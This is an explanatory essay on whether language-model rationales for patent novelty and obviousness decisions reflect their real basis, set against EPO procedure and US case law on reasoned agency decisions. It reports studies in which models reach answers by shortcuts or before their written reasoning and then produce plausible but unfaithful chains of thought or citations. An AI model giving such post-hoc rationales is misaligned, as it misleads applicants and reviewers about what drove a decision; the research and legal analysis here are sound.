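# Reasons for AI-Assisted Patent Decisions: What the Law Requires and Whether Language Models Give Their Real Ones

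## How patents are examined and what it means for a reason to be faithful

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from exploiting an invention commercially for a limited term, usually up to twenty years from filing. Before granting one, most large patent offices examine whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious, and an office that refuses has to state its reasons. Offices now use AI to search earlier documents and to sort applications by technical field, and some are trying it out for drafting. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write a refusal in seconds, with reasons and paragraph references. It is much harder to check whether those reasons are what produced the refusal.

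### From filing to appeal

The European Patent Office (EPO) has a fairly typical procedure, which its *European Patent Guide* divides into two main stages. It starts when an applicant files a description of the invention and one or more claims. A claim is a sentence that defines what the applicant wants to protect by naming its features, which can be components, steps or properties. The office gives the application classification symbols, which are codes for technical fields (G06 for computing, G10L for speech analysis). These symbols help route the application to the right examiners and find earlier patents in the same field.

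An examiner then searches the prior art, which is everything that was public before the application's relevant date. This includes patents, journal articles, conference talks and products on sale, anywhere in the world and in any language. The examiner writes a search report with a preliminary opinion on whether the invention is patentable, and the office publishes the application and the report.

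The second stage, substantive examination, begins at the applicant's request. Three technically qualified examiners are responsible for the file, though one does most of the work until a decision is due. If that examiner has objections, the applicant receives a written communication with reasons, generally called an office action. The applicant can argue back, amend the claims, or both. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the application counts as withdrawn. There may be several rounds, and sometimes a hearing by videoconference, before the three examiners together grant or refuse the patent. According to the EPO's *5.4 Examination procedure*, a chapter of the same guide, a refusal must state its grounds, and the applicant must have had a chance to comment on each. An applicant who still disagrees can go to the boards of appeal, the EPO's independent judicial body.

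Most of the argument in an office action concerns novelty or inventive step. Novelty is the simpler test. The EPO's *Novelty, Entry level* (2024), a training text for examiners, describes the standard method, in which the examiner lists all the technical features of the claim and checks whether a single earlier document discloses all of them. If one does, the claim is not new. The examiner may not combine features from several documents, a rule also stated in the EPO's *Part G*, the patentability part of its examination guidelines (2025 edition).

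Inventive step, which US law calls non-obviousness, requires that the claim was not obvious to a skilled person, meaning a hypothetical practitioner in the field. To assess this, the examiner may combine documents, but only if combining them would have been obvious to the skilled person at the time of filing. The EPO's *D. Inventive step* reports a decision in which the boards of appeal confirmed this condition.

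### An invented example

Suppose an applicant makes the claim below. The example is made up, but *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) also uses a three-step text-classification claim to explain what a feature is.

> A method of classifying a text document, comprising (a) splitting the document into sentences, (b) computing a numerical vector for each sentence with a neural network, and (c) before choosing a label for the document, dropping every sentence whose vector nearly duplicates an earlier one.

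The search turns up one close document, D1, a patent application about sorting a company's incoming mail. In paragraph 12 of D1, a program splits each letter into sentences. In paragraph 15, a neural network turns each sentence into a vector. In paragraph 18, the program averages all the vectors and picks a label based on the average. D1 never mentions dropping a sentence.

So the claim is new over D1, because feature (c) is missing from it. An examiner might write:

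> D1 discloses a method of classifying a text document, comprising splitting the document into sentences (paragraph 12) and computing a vector for each sentence with a neural network (paragraph 15). D1 does not disclose feature (c), since every sentence contributes to the label (paragraph 18). The subject-matter of claim 1 is therefore new over D1.

In real European opinions, an examiner who objects to a claim uses much the same format, reciting the claim and putting passage references in parentheses after its features.

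The reasons for "new" are harder to document than the reasons for "not new". One paragraph is enough to show that D1 discloses (a), but the examiner has to have considered the whole document, including what it only implies, to show that D1 does not disclose (c). Under the EPO's *Part G*, a document takes away the novelty of anything "derivable directly and unambiguously" from it, so a text that relies on the stretchiness of rubber discloses an elastic material even if it never uses the word "elastic". A general disclosure does not take away the novelty of something more specific. In the training text's example, an aluminium box is new compared with a metal box, but a metal box is not new compared with an aluminium one. Even if paragraph 18 had mentioned "ignoring unhelpful text", that would be too general to disclose (c).

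A claim must involve an inventive step as well as being new. Suppose a second document, D2, describes deleting near-duplicate sentences from a newspaper archive to save storage. D2 does not affect novelty, because it discloses neither the vectors nor the labelling. But the claim could still fail for lack of inventive step if a skilled person would have thought of applying D2's technique to D1's mail sorter.

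Suppose the applicant had originally filed the claim with only (a) and (b). D1 discloses both, the examiner objects, and the applicant replies by adding (c). Each added feature narrows the claim and makes it longer. Applicants often do this, so granted claims tend to be longer than those first filed. Knappich and colleagues point out that this makes claim length a strong clue to the verdict in datasets built from examination records. A system can use the clue without looking at any prior art, which makes it a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the task calls for.

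### How a language model produces a verdict and a rationale

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and picks one. Given the claim, D1 and a request for a reasoned decision, the model generates a verdict ("novel" or "not novel") and a rationale, which is free text giving reasons. The same process produces both, and nothing in it forces the rationale to describe how the model reached the verdict.

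If a model gives its verdict before its rationale, the rationale cannot have influenced the verdict. The reasons may still match whatever led to the verdict, but there is no guarantee that they do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this point about an older design, in which a separate component was trained on examples of textual explanations to explain a model's decisions. Such training favours convincing text, whether or not it is true to the model.

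If the reasoning comes first, as a so-called chain of thought, the verdict can at least draw on it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a neat way to think about whether it does. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. Information can travel from P through C to A, or it can go straight from P to A and bypass the written reasoning. For the chain to be faithful they require three things:

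- Sufficiency: the chain pins down the answer. Formally, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once one has read the chain, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: once one has the chain, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain, so that altering the chain can alter the answer.

A model's chain of thought is incomplete if it compares features but doesn't mention that the length of the claim in the prompt changed the verdict.

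Experiments suggest that the bypass is common and depends on how hard the question is for the model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the internal activations of five small models just before they began to reason, and tried to predict the final yes-or-no answer from those activations alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally helped the models most, the predictions scored between 0.69 and 0.88. The researchers also pushed the activations towards the wrong answer. One model, asked about a sentence on sport, then supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

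The pattern also holds for much larger models, though less clearly. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open-weight models trained to reason at length. On general-knowledge questions, they could read the final answer from the activations long before it appeared in the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the answer appeared in both at almost the same time for DeepSeek-R1, but a noticeable gap remained for GPT-OSS.

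In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by the small Google model Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on grade-school arithmetic, but 40.9% of the time on a set of hard reasoning problems. The kind of corruption differed between those two sets, but a matched comparison showed the same pattern, with changed numbers leading to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on hard multi-step arithmetic.

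It is not obvious where a novelty decision falls on this range. Comparing a claim with a long technical document is hard, which suggests that a model would need its written reasoning. But a model that uses a shortcut, such as going by the claim's length, can decide without making the comparison and still write one along the way or afterwards.

### Correct, grounded, plausible, faithful

A rationale can be good in four ways. It is correct if what it states about the claim and the prior art is true and leads, under the law, to the right verdict. It is grounded if the passages it cites support its statements. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the verdict. The definitions of plausible and faithful follow Jacovi and Goldberg, who took them from earlier work and warned that researchers kept confusing the two.

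The example can show how all four differ. Here "plausible" means convincing to someone who has read the claim but has not opened D1, and we assume that paragraph 3 of D1 gives the opening hours of a mail room.

| Rationale | What produced the verdict | Correct | Grounded | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Novel. (c) missing, cf. paragraph 3." | Claim length | Yes | No | No | No |
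| "Not novel. D1 splits text into sentences (paragraph 12) and computes a vector for each (paragraph 15)." | Similar titles | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Not novel. D1 discloses (a) and (b) in paragraphs 12 and 15, and drops repetitive sentences before labelling in paragraph 18." | Similar titles | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Novel, because the claim is long and contains the word 'wherein'." | Claim length and the word "wherein" | No | No | No | Yes |
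| "Novel. D1 discloses (a) in paragraph 12 and (b) in paragraph 15, but every sentence counts towards the label in paragraph 18, so (c) is missing." | Claim length | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row is troublesome because a model that had compared the features could have generated the same rationale. The verdict is right, the citations are real, and an examiner who looks them up will find what the rationale describes. The two models would differ only on another case. If someone pads the two-feature claim with empty phrases until it is as long as the three-feature one, the model that decides by length will call it novel too, although D1 discloses all of it.

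Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied this problem in systems that cite retrieved documents in their answers. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite whichever retrieved document agrees. They call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it, and they found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

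That figure probably should not be applied to other systems. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. They let the model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied the four words into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the citation moved to the plot summary. This happened for 9% to 15% of the cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for about 3% on a fourth set drawn from the web. The test shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but it does not quite prove that the passage first cited played no part in the answer. The result is still a bad sign for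 patent work, because patent documents tend to repeat the same terms, so many paragraphs contain matching words.

Reading a rationale carefully will not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In their view, human ratings measure plausibility instead. They also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, so they prefer to ask how faithful it is and on which inputs. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases one on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, much as with the padded claim. The tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and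 the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Why public bodies give reasons

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reasons are for. Public bodies give reasons, first of all, so that the person affected can respond. An applicant who learns that paragraphs 12 and 15 of D1 disclose features (a) and (b) can dispute the reading of those paragraphs or add feature (c). A correct and grounded rationale makes this possible to some extent, whatever produced the verdict. But if claim length drove the verdict, an applicant who argues about paragraph 15 is disputing something that did not affect it, and lengthening the claim would have helped more.

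Reasons also allow a court or a board of appeal to review the decision without repeating the whole examination. The reviewers can compare the stated reasons with the documents and the law to check whether they are correct and grounded. Each legal system determines whether reviewers may also ask if these were the office's actual reasons.

Writing out reasons can also change the writer's mind. An examiner who has to cite a paragraph number for every feature may find none for (c) and drop the objection. This can happen only if the writing comes before the decision and can affect it. A rationale that a model generates after its verdict cannot change that verdict, and a chain of thought can do so only to the extent that the verdict depends on what the chain contains.

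## United States courts and the examiner's stated reasons

American courts have often sent patent decisions back because the reasons given were inadequate, but they rarely ask whether reasons that look adequate were the real ones. That question matters more when a language model can write adequate-looking reasons in seconds.

When an examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejects an applicant's claims, the applicant can appeal to a panel of administrative judges inside the office. The panel is part of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, formerly the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences; lawyers call both "the Board". The next appeal is usually to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. It reviews the Board's decision, not the examiner's, though the Board can adopt the examiner's reasoning as its own. Under the Administrative Procedure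 Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, the court must set aside a decision that is arbitrary or not supported by substantial evidence. The substantial evidence standard is fairly low, requiring only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, even if the court would have weighed it differently.

### A television menu and a helicopter game

Sang-Su Lee applied for a patent on a way of showing viewers how to use a television's settings. Judge Newman (2002) took claim 10 as representative in *In Re Sang-Su Lee*. The claim covers a method in which a video display device checks whether the user has selected a demonstration mode, opens a menu of picture functions, and then automatically demonstrates how to select and adjust them.

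The examiner rejected the claim as obvious over two documents. One was Nortrup's patent on a television with an on-screen menu for adjusting picture and sound, but no demonstration of how to use it. The other was the *Thunderchopper Helicopter Operations Handbook*, the manual for a video game. The game had a demonstration mode that showed people how to play, but the manual did not mention picture or sound settings. Each document covered part of the claim, and the dispute was about why anyone would have combined them.

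Lee pressed the examiner on this. The examiner answered that a demonstration mode is "just a programmable feature" that many devices could use, and that it is user-friendly and works as a tutorial. The Board called this answer well reasoned and adopted it. It also held that neither document needed to contain any specific hint, because the "common knowledge and common sense" of a skilled person were enough. It did not explain what that knowledge was. Lee asked the Board to reconsider, and five years later it stood by its decision.

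The Federal Circuit vacated the decision and sent the case back, without holding that Lee's method deserved a patent. Newman objected that an agency must not only reach a sound result but also set out its findings, point to the evidence for them and explain how it applied the law, because otherwise a court has nothing to review. In a later passage that IPBiz's *Common sense in obviousness* (2005) quotes, the court added that examiners and the Board may rely on general knowledge only if they articulate it and place it on the record. It said they may use common sense to analyse evidence but not as a substitute for it.

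Some people thought this would make silly patents harder to refuse, since people rarely write down what everyone knows. IPBiz quotes Hall and Harhoff, who gave the example of a patent on a method of swinging that children had used for years. The office issued it in April 2002, three months after *Lee*. IPBiz found the argument silly and noted that the swing patent did not survive. Still, examiners have to find a document or write an explanation even for a point that seems too obvious to need either, and language models make this sort of work easier.

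### The Chenery rule

At oral argument in *Lee*, the office's lawyer offered other grounds for upholding the rejection, but the court refused to consider them. An appeals court can usually affirm a lower court's judgment for a different reason, but it judges an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on. *Thought for the Day*, a post on the blog 717 Madison Place, cites *Lee* to show this difference. If a lawyer could supply new grounds on appeal, the applicant would have had no fair chance to answer them, and the court would be making a decision that belongs to the agency.

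The rule takes its name from *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*, a 1943 Supreme Court case about the reorganisation of a holding company whose managers had bought its shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission had ruled against the managers based on principles from earlier court decisions. The Court held that those principles did not support the Commission's order. Other findings might have justified the order, but the Commission had not made them, so the Court did not uphold it.

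An agency that loses in this way can try again. The Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result with a new rationale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1947). The same may have happened to Lee. In *In re Sang Su Lee* (2008), the Federal Circuit upheld a decision against an applicant of the same name, whose application serial number differs by one digit from the one in the 2002 opinion. Two of the three judges had also decided the 2002 case. The judgment contains only the word "affirmed" and a citation to the rule that lets the court omit an opinion.

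The Chenery rule concerns who gives the reason for a decision and when. It does not ban the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues found in models that answer first and look for a citation afterwards. Suppose a model reaches the verdict "not novel" and then generates a rationale, and an examiner signs both an hour later. The rationale came after the model's verdict but before the office's decision, so the rule does not exclude it as a late justification.

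The wording of the rule is a little ambiguous on this point. At the end of its opinion, the Supreme Court (1943) referred to "the grounds upon which the agency acted", which could mean the agency's real reasons. But it also required the record to disclose those grounds, and in practice courts take them from the agency's written decision.

### How much the office has to explain

Section 132 of the patent statute sets the minimum explanation the patent office must give during examination. When the office rejects a claim, it must notify the applicant, state its reasons, and provide any information and references that would help the applicant judge whether to continue with the application. *In Re Jung* (Judge Linn, 2011) shows that a very brief explanation can meet this requirement.

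Edward Jung and Lowell Wood applied for a patent on a light-sensor array. The disputed feature was a "well-charge-level controller", which controls how much electrical charge sits in part of the sensor. The examiner equated it with "controller 340" in an earlier patent to Kalnitsky and others, and cited the columns and lines that described that part. The applicants replied that the two controllers were different but did not explain how. They explained the difference only before the Board, arguing that their controller adjusted the charge more or less continuously, while Kalnitsky's only reset it. The Board answered that nothing in the claim required continuous adjustment.

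In court, the applicants argued that the examiner should have put his interpretation of the claims on the record and accounted for any apparent differences between the claims and Kalnitsky before they had to respond on the merits. Linn disagreed. A rejection violates section 132 only if it is so uninformative that the applicant cannot recognise and try to counter the grounds. The examiner does not have to interpret every term or deal in advance with every possible reply. The column and line references were more than enough, and the applicants' own response showed that they understood the rejection.

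A rejection can meet the notice requirement and still be wrong. In the same case, the Board overturned the examiner's rejection of claim 5, which added a particular form of automatic control. The examiner had asserted that a cited passage described "proportional" control, but had not explained how the passage fit the term as control engineers use it.

An AI draft could easily pass this test and still be wrong. One of the rationales for rejecting the three-feature claim to the invented mail sorter was that paragraph 18 of D1 describes dropping repetitive sentences. The paragraph actually describes averaging, but the false statement is precise enough for the applicant to dispute. The applicant should win by pointing out the error, and a complaint about lack of notice would probably fail.

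A rejection for obviousness needs more explanation, because finding each feature somewhere in the prior art is not enough. The Federal Circuit required "articulated reasoning with some rational underpinning" for the conclusion that a combination was obvious in *In re Kahn* (2006), which the law firm Oblon quotes in *Board reverses examiners rejection as based on mere conclusory statements*.

The Supreme Court endorsed that sentence a year later in *KSR v. Teleflex*, a case about attaching an electronic sensor to an adjustable car pedal. It added that the analysis should be explicit so that courts can review it. But *KSR* also made it easier for examiners to justify combining documents. The Court held that the Federal Circuit had been too rigid in applying its test, which looked for a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. The reason to combine can also come from market demand,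 a known problem or the ordinary creativity of a skilled person, and examiners may use common sense.

After *KSR*, the Board in *Lee* would have had a stronger basis for holding that no document had to contain a specific hint, but it would still have had to explain its decision. Venable's *In Re Vaidyanathan* (2010) reports that the Federal Circuit continued to require a reviewable explanation of the evidence and the rationale, though in a decision that does not bind later panels. Even so, a finding of obviousness can now rely substantially on common sense. In 2020, according to IP Update, the court upheld a finding that claims to space-saving aircraft lavatories were obvious because a skilled person would have used common sense to add a feature missing from the prior art.

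### "Additional information"

NuVasive owned a patent on a spinal implant with markers that show up on X-rays, including two near the middle. Its competitor Medtronic challenged the patent before the Board, citing product brochures for other implants and an earlier patent application by Baccelli. Medtronic's expert said it was common sense to put markers in the middle because they would give "additional information" about the implant's position. The Board found the claims obvious.

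In *In Re NuVasive*, Judge Wallach (2016) found that most of the Board's reasoning summarised the two companies' arguments. The Board had rejected NuVasive's points, partly because they underestimated the skill of surgeons, but had never explained why it accepted Medtronic's. It had not identified what the additional information would be, how a surgeon would use it or why it would help. It did credit testimony that central markers improve alignment, but that testimony came from NuVasive's own expert and concerned benefits recognised only after the patent's priority date, so it could not show what a skilled person would have wanted beforehand. The patent office's lawyer argued that the Board had "effectively" adopted Medtronic's position. Wallach replied that the Board had not expressly adopted that position or given reasons for crediting it, and that the position was itself conclusory. The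 court vacated the decision and sent the case back to the Board.

Wallach contrasted this with a dispute between Nike and Adidas. In that case, an earlier document described reducing production waste as preferable, and a well-known knitting technique avoided waste by eliminating the cutting step, so a skilled person had a specific reason to combine the two. The Board's explanation does not have to be elegant, and the court will uphold a decision if it can reasonably follow the Board's reasoning.

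The court still applies this rule, including to appeals from ordinary examination such as *In re Theripion*. Noonan (2023) uses that case to illustrate that the Board cannot avoid review of its reasoning, or of its failure to give any. Noonan (2025) describes a case about radiation detectors in which the office's Acting Director argued on appeal that an earlier patent repeatedly acknowledged that radiation scatters in all directions. The Board had made no findings about how that patent described scattering, and the court held that the Board's own explanation had to be enough to support its decision.

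Now suppose that an examiner wants to reject the three-feature mail-sorter claim by combining D1 with D2, the document about deleting near-duplicate sentences from a newspaper archive. "It would have been obvious to combine them to improve the results" has the same defect as "additional information". This is much better:

> D1 averages the vectors of all sentences, so a sentence that appears five times counts five times towards the label. A skilled person would have used D2's technique to remove the repetitions first.

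The explanation is specific, and someone who knows the field can check it. But language models are good at writing such explanations, and a model could probably write a similar one for pairs of documents that no skilled person would have combined. A human examiner who has not thought about a combination will often struggle to give a specific reason for it, so a court that requires specific reasons gets some indirect assurance that the examiner thought about the combination. The court gets much less assurance when a model writes the reasons.

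### Does the reason have to be the real one?

The classic authority against questioning officials about their decisions is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City Stockyards, and the agents sued. The trial court let them depose the Secretary and question him at trial about how he had reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed this, because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

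An applicant would want to ask much the same questions of an examiner who had signed an AI draft, such as how long the examiner spent on D1 and whether they opened it at all. *Morgan* makes it very hard to get an answer, even though the Court had held in 1936, in an earlier round of the same case, that the official who decides must actually consider the evidence.

The main case on the other side is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (Supreme Court, 2019). In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce announced that the 2020 census would include a question about citizenship. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found that the evidence did not match this explanation. The Secretary had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that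 he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but saw his own job as to "find the best rationale". The director first tried and failed to get the Department of Homeland Security and the immigration courts' office to request the data. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after the Secretary himself had contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the data.

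Earlier in its opinion, the Court had held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence before the Secretary. In the vocabulary used for rationales, the explanation could pass as grounded, but it was not faithful. The Court still sent the decision back, because the duty to explain is meant to produce genuine reasons that courts and the public can examine, and this one "seems to have been contrived".

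The Court kept the exception narrow. Judges ordinarily consider only the agency's explanation at the time and the existing record. They may not reject a stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones, and they may inquire into an official's thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Here the Voting Rights Act was the only stated reason, and it had played an insignificant part in the decision. Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He predicted that opponents of any decision could now allege pretext and force agencies into endless discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must give the other documents and testimony.

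### A draft signed by an examiner

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on a patent rejection that a language model drafted and an examiner signed. Existing cases support two quite different views of such a rejection.

The applicant might first have filed the mail-sorter claim with only features (a) and (b). In this example, an AI tool returns "not novel" and drafts a rejection, which the examiner signs. The rejection correctly cites paragraphs 12 and 15 of D1, but the deciding factor in the model's verdict was that the two documents have similar titles.

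On one view, the examiner's signature makes the text the office's reason, however it was drafted. Officials have long signed what other people wrote, and *Morgan* protects their consultations with subordinates. Even in the census case, the Supreme Court saw nothing improper in an agency head arriving with a preference and having staff lawyers work out the legal basis for it. This view seems clearly right if the examiner opened D1, read both paragraphs and agreed that they disclose (a) and (b). The examiner then has a reason for the rejection, and the model's reliance on titles matters no more than if a colleague had guessed correctly which document to read.

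The view that relies on the signature is less convincing if the examiner never opened D1. Two cases where the Board was said to have adopted someone else's reasoning offer little help, because both depended on what the written reasons contained. In *Lee*, the Board expressly adopted the examiner's answer, and the court found very little in it. In *NuVasive*, the court would not accept that the Board had "effectively" adopted a party's argument. A fluent draft with correct citations contains everything the judges found missing, and signing it is about as express as adoption gets. Relying on the signature therefore treats an examiner who spent three hours on D1 the same as one who spent ten seconds on the draft.

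The opposing view is that the examiner who spent ten seconds has concealed the real ground for the rejection, which was that the tool returned "not novel". The office action does not mention this, so the applicant will argue about paragraph 15 even though no person ever compared it with the claim. The census case gives this view some support, since there too the stated reason had little to do with the decision. Instructing a model to draft a rejection of claim 1 over D1 is also fairly close to an instruction to find the best rationale.

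The analogy is imperfect, though. The Commerce staff searched for a reason they could give, whereas an examiner who trusts the tool probably believes that paragraphs 12 and 15 are why the claim fails and has not checked. That might be careless, but it is hard to call contrived. A court could decide that signing without reading is "improper behavior" even when nobody meant to deceive, but that would extend the exception. If the examiner had glanced at the two paragraphs, the government could also argue that the stated reason played some part, and the Court tolerates unstated reasons alongside a stated one.

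Proof would also be difficult. In the census case, the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. An office action and a list of cited documents show almost nothing about what an examiner read. Logs from the USPTO's AI tools might show more, if they recorded when the model produced the draft, whether the examiner opened D1 and what the examiner changed. It is unclear whether an applicant could get them. *Morgan* concerned the questioning of an official, and a model's output is not a person's mental process. But a log of what the examiner opened would disclose much of what the stockyard agents were not allowed to ask about, so the government would have a decent argument for withholding it.

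Even an applicant who proved all this might gain little. The usual remedy is to send the case back, and the examiner could then read D1, find that it does disclose both features, and issue the same rejection word for word. If a novelty rejection is plainly correct, arguing that the real ground is missing from the text would probably only delay the case.

It has more force where the outcome depends on judgment. Two careful examiners could disagree about whether a skilled person would have applied the newspaper archive's technique to the mail sorter, and a court reviewing for substantial evidence might well uphold either answer. That deference makes sense if someone with technical training has weighed the evidence, but no one has done so if the model picked the answer because of the claim's length and the examiner went along with it. An appeal to the Board helps, because the Board reviews the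 disputed points afresh and writes its own decision. But this protects only applicants who appeal, and only if the Board's judges also weigh the evidence themselves.

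## The European Patent Office: reasoned decisions and AI drafting

The EPO must give reasons under two provisions of the European Patent Convention, the treaty that created it. Rule 111(2) requires reasons for every decision a party can appeal. Article 113(1) lets the office base a decision only on grounds or evidence the parties have had a chance to comment on. Both provisions are much older than the AI tools the office now gives its examiners.

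### What the boards of appeal require

The boards of appeal have read Article 113(1) broadly. In decision T 951/92, a board held that "grounds" means the essential legal and factual reasoning behind a refusal, not just the name of the requirement that the application fails. If an examiner objects to the three-feature mail-sorter claim by writing only "lack of inventive step", the office cannot refuse the application until it has told the applicant which documents it would combine and why, and has given the applicant time to reply.

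Rule 111(2) also requires the reasons to be coherent. In T 278/00, an examining division had refused an application for a group of chemical compounds, but its findings contradicted each other and the board could not tell which were supposed to be right. The board held that a decision must set out, in a logical sequence, the arguments that justify its result, so that the applicant and the board can examine whether it was justified. The board set the refusal aside, sent the case back to the division and ordered a refund of the appeal fee.

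The office refunds the fee only if it committed a substantial procedural violation and a refund would be fair. A wrong reason is not normally such a violation. If a division wrongly states that paragraph 18 of D1 describes dropping repetitive sentences, the board can correct the mistake, but the applicant will probably not get the fee back. The applicant has a much better case for a refund if the division states in one place that paragraph 18 describes dropping sentences and in another that it describes averaging all of them, and the refusal depends on which is true.

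A board of appeal also has more freedom than the Federal Circuit has under the *Chenery* rule. It can exercise any power that the examining division had, so it does not always send a case back when the division's reasons were bad. It may instead uphold the refusal on a ground the division never used, as long as the applicant can comment on that ground first.

Neither provision directly requires the written reasons to be the real ones. A draft that contradicts itself could fail under T 278/00, but a consistent draft would pass even if the model had reached its verdict because two documents have similar titles. Article 113(1) may leave slightly more room for a challenge, because it concerns what a decision is "based on". If the examiners relied on a model's private analysis of D1 and left it out of their letter, the applicant could argue that they never had a chance to comment on it. The obvious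 reply is that the decision is based on D1, which the applicant has read.

Examiners must also give reasons for some smaller decisions. According to *EPO Guidelines 2026* by Solve Intelligence, which sells AI software to patent attorneys, the 2026 edition of the examination guidelines requires a division that declines to admit amended claims to explain why they are not allowable at first sight. If this would take as much discussion as a full examination, the division should admit the claims and examine them. An examiner who pastes in three pages of generated argument could therefore undermine the decision, because such a long explanation suggests that the question was not simple.

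### PreSearch

Examiners use the EPO's most established AI tools long before anyone writes a decision. One of these tools, PreSearch, lists possibly relevant documents at the start of the examiner's work. *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*, by the office's chief operating officer, Aledo Lopez, describes it as a set of "providers" whose results go into one ranked list. Some providers are conventional, such as the one that collects documents the applicant or other patent offices have already cited. Others turn documents into vectors and compare them by meaning, or follow citations from one document to the next.

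One provider uses a language model to turn the claims into search terms. In slides from the EPO (2025), the generated queries group alternatives such as "edge", "border" and "edge-forming", and look for them close to words like "means" or "device". The office trained this feature on queries from real examiners. A later addition takes search terms from the passages that describe an application's drawings, because some inventions are easier to find through their drawings than through their claims.

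The EPO puts the accuracy of PreSearch at about 72% for 80 viewed documents. It does not define accuracy, but the figure presumably measures how often, or how completely, the first 80 documents include the relevant ones. If so, examiners would have to find a good part of the relevant prior art another way.

Examiners still run their own searches. But Bastian Best, who attended the office's 2026 conference on search and examination, warns applicants in *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?* (2026) that an examiner often has a "pre-cooked" list of documents before opening the file. He advises applicants to draft precisely enough to distinguish their applications from whatever documents the AI has grouped with them.

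### Minutes of hearings

In May 2025 the office began using AI to help write the minutes of oral proceedings, the hearings at which applicants and opponents argue their case before a division. According to the EPO's *Notice of the European Patent Office dated 7 April 2025* (2025), the office records and transcribes the whole hearing, then uses AI to help the division draft minutes from the transcript. The division remains responsible for the content, and the chair and one other member authenticate the minutes.

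The recording and the transcript do not go into the public file, and the parties cannot see them. The office deletes both once it has issued the minutes. The parties may not make their own recordings.

The pilot covered about 150 hearings and, by the office's estimate, saved 15 days of examiners' time, or roughly a tenth of a working day per hearing. The saving was modest, but the office was satisfied, and the EPO's *Use of AI to support minute-taking in examination and opposition oral proceedings* announced that the method would be extended during 2026 to all hearings in examination and opposition. The office has since added hearings on unitary patents, which cover many EU countries at once.

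Minutes can matter a lot on appeal. An applicant who complains that the division refused the application on a ground nobody had discussed will usually cite the minutes, and so will the board. If the AI omits a remark and nobody on the division notices, the recording could show what was said, but it no longer exists by the time the applicant reads the minutes. A party can still ask the division to correct them. The law firm Mathys & Squire's *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination* (2026) advises parties to keep their own detailed notes.

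The office keeps the recordings private by treating them as preparatory documents under Rule 144(b), which excludes drafts and other material used to prepare decisions from the public file. A model's first draft of a refusal seems to fit that description at least as well as a recording does. If so, an applicant who wanted to know how much of the refusal the examiner had written would find no draft in the file to compare it with.

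### Drafting tools and the 2026 pilot

AI supplies material for examiners to use in the search and the minutes, but in drafting it can supply the reasons themselves. According to the EPO's *Key achievements*, a review of its work in 2025, stakeholder panels on quality found that the office could substantiate its objections better and structure its letters more clearly. The office responded with a new drafting tool, which it gave to a first group of pilot users that year.

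The first version handles letters at the search stage. It lets examiners reuse the notes and analyses they made in ANSERA, the office's search system, so a comment written next to paragraph 15 of D1 can go straight into the opinion. This could make reasons more faithful and better grounded, because the letter would contain what the examiner noted while reading. But the tool also has a built-in AI assistant, pictured in the office's digital transformation report. The office intends to extend the tool to every substantive phase of the procedure.

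A separate assistant, DFR-AI, is built into the digital case file. Examiners can ask it questions about the documents in ordinary language, and have it summarise, translate or draft. The office tells examiners to verify everything the assistant produces. It planned to give more examiners access during 2026.

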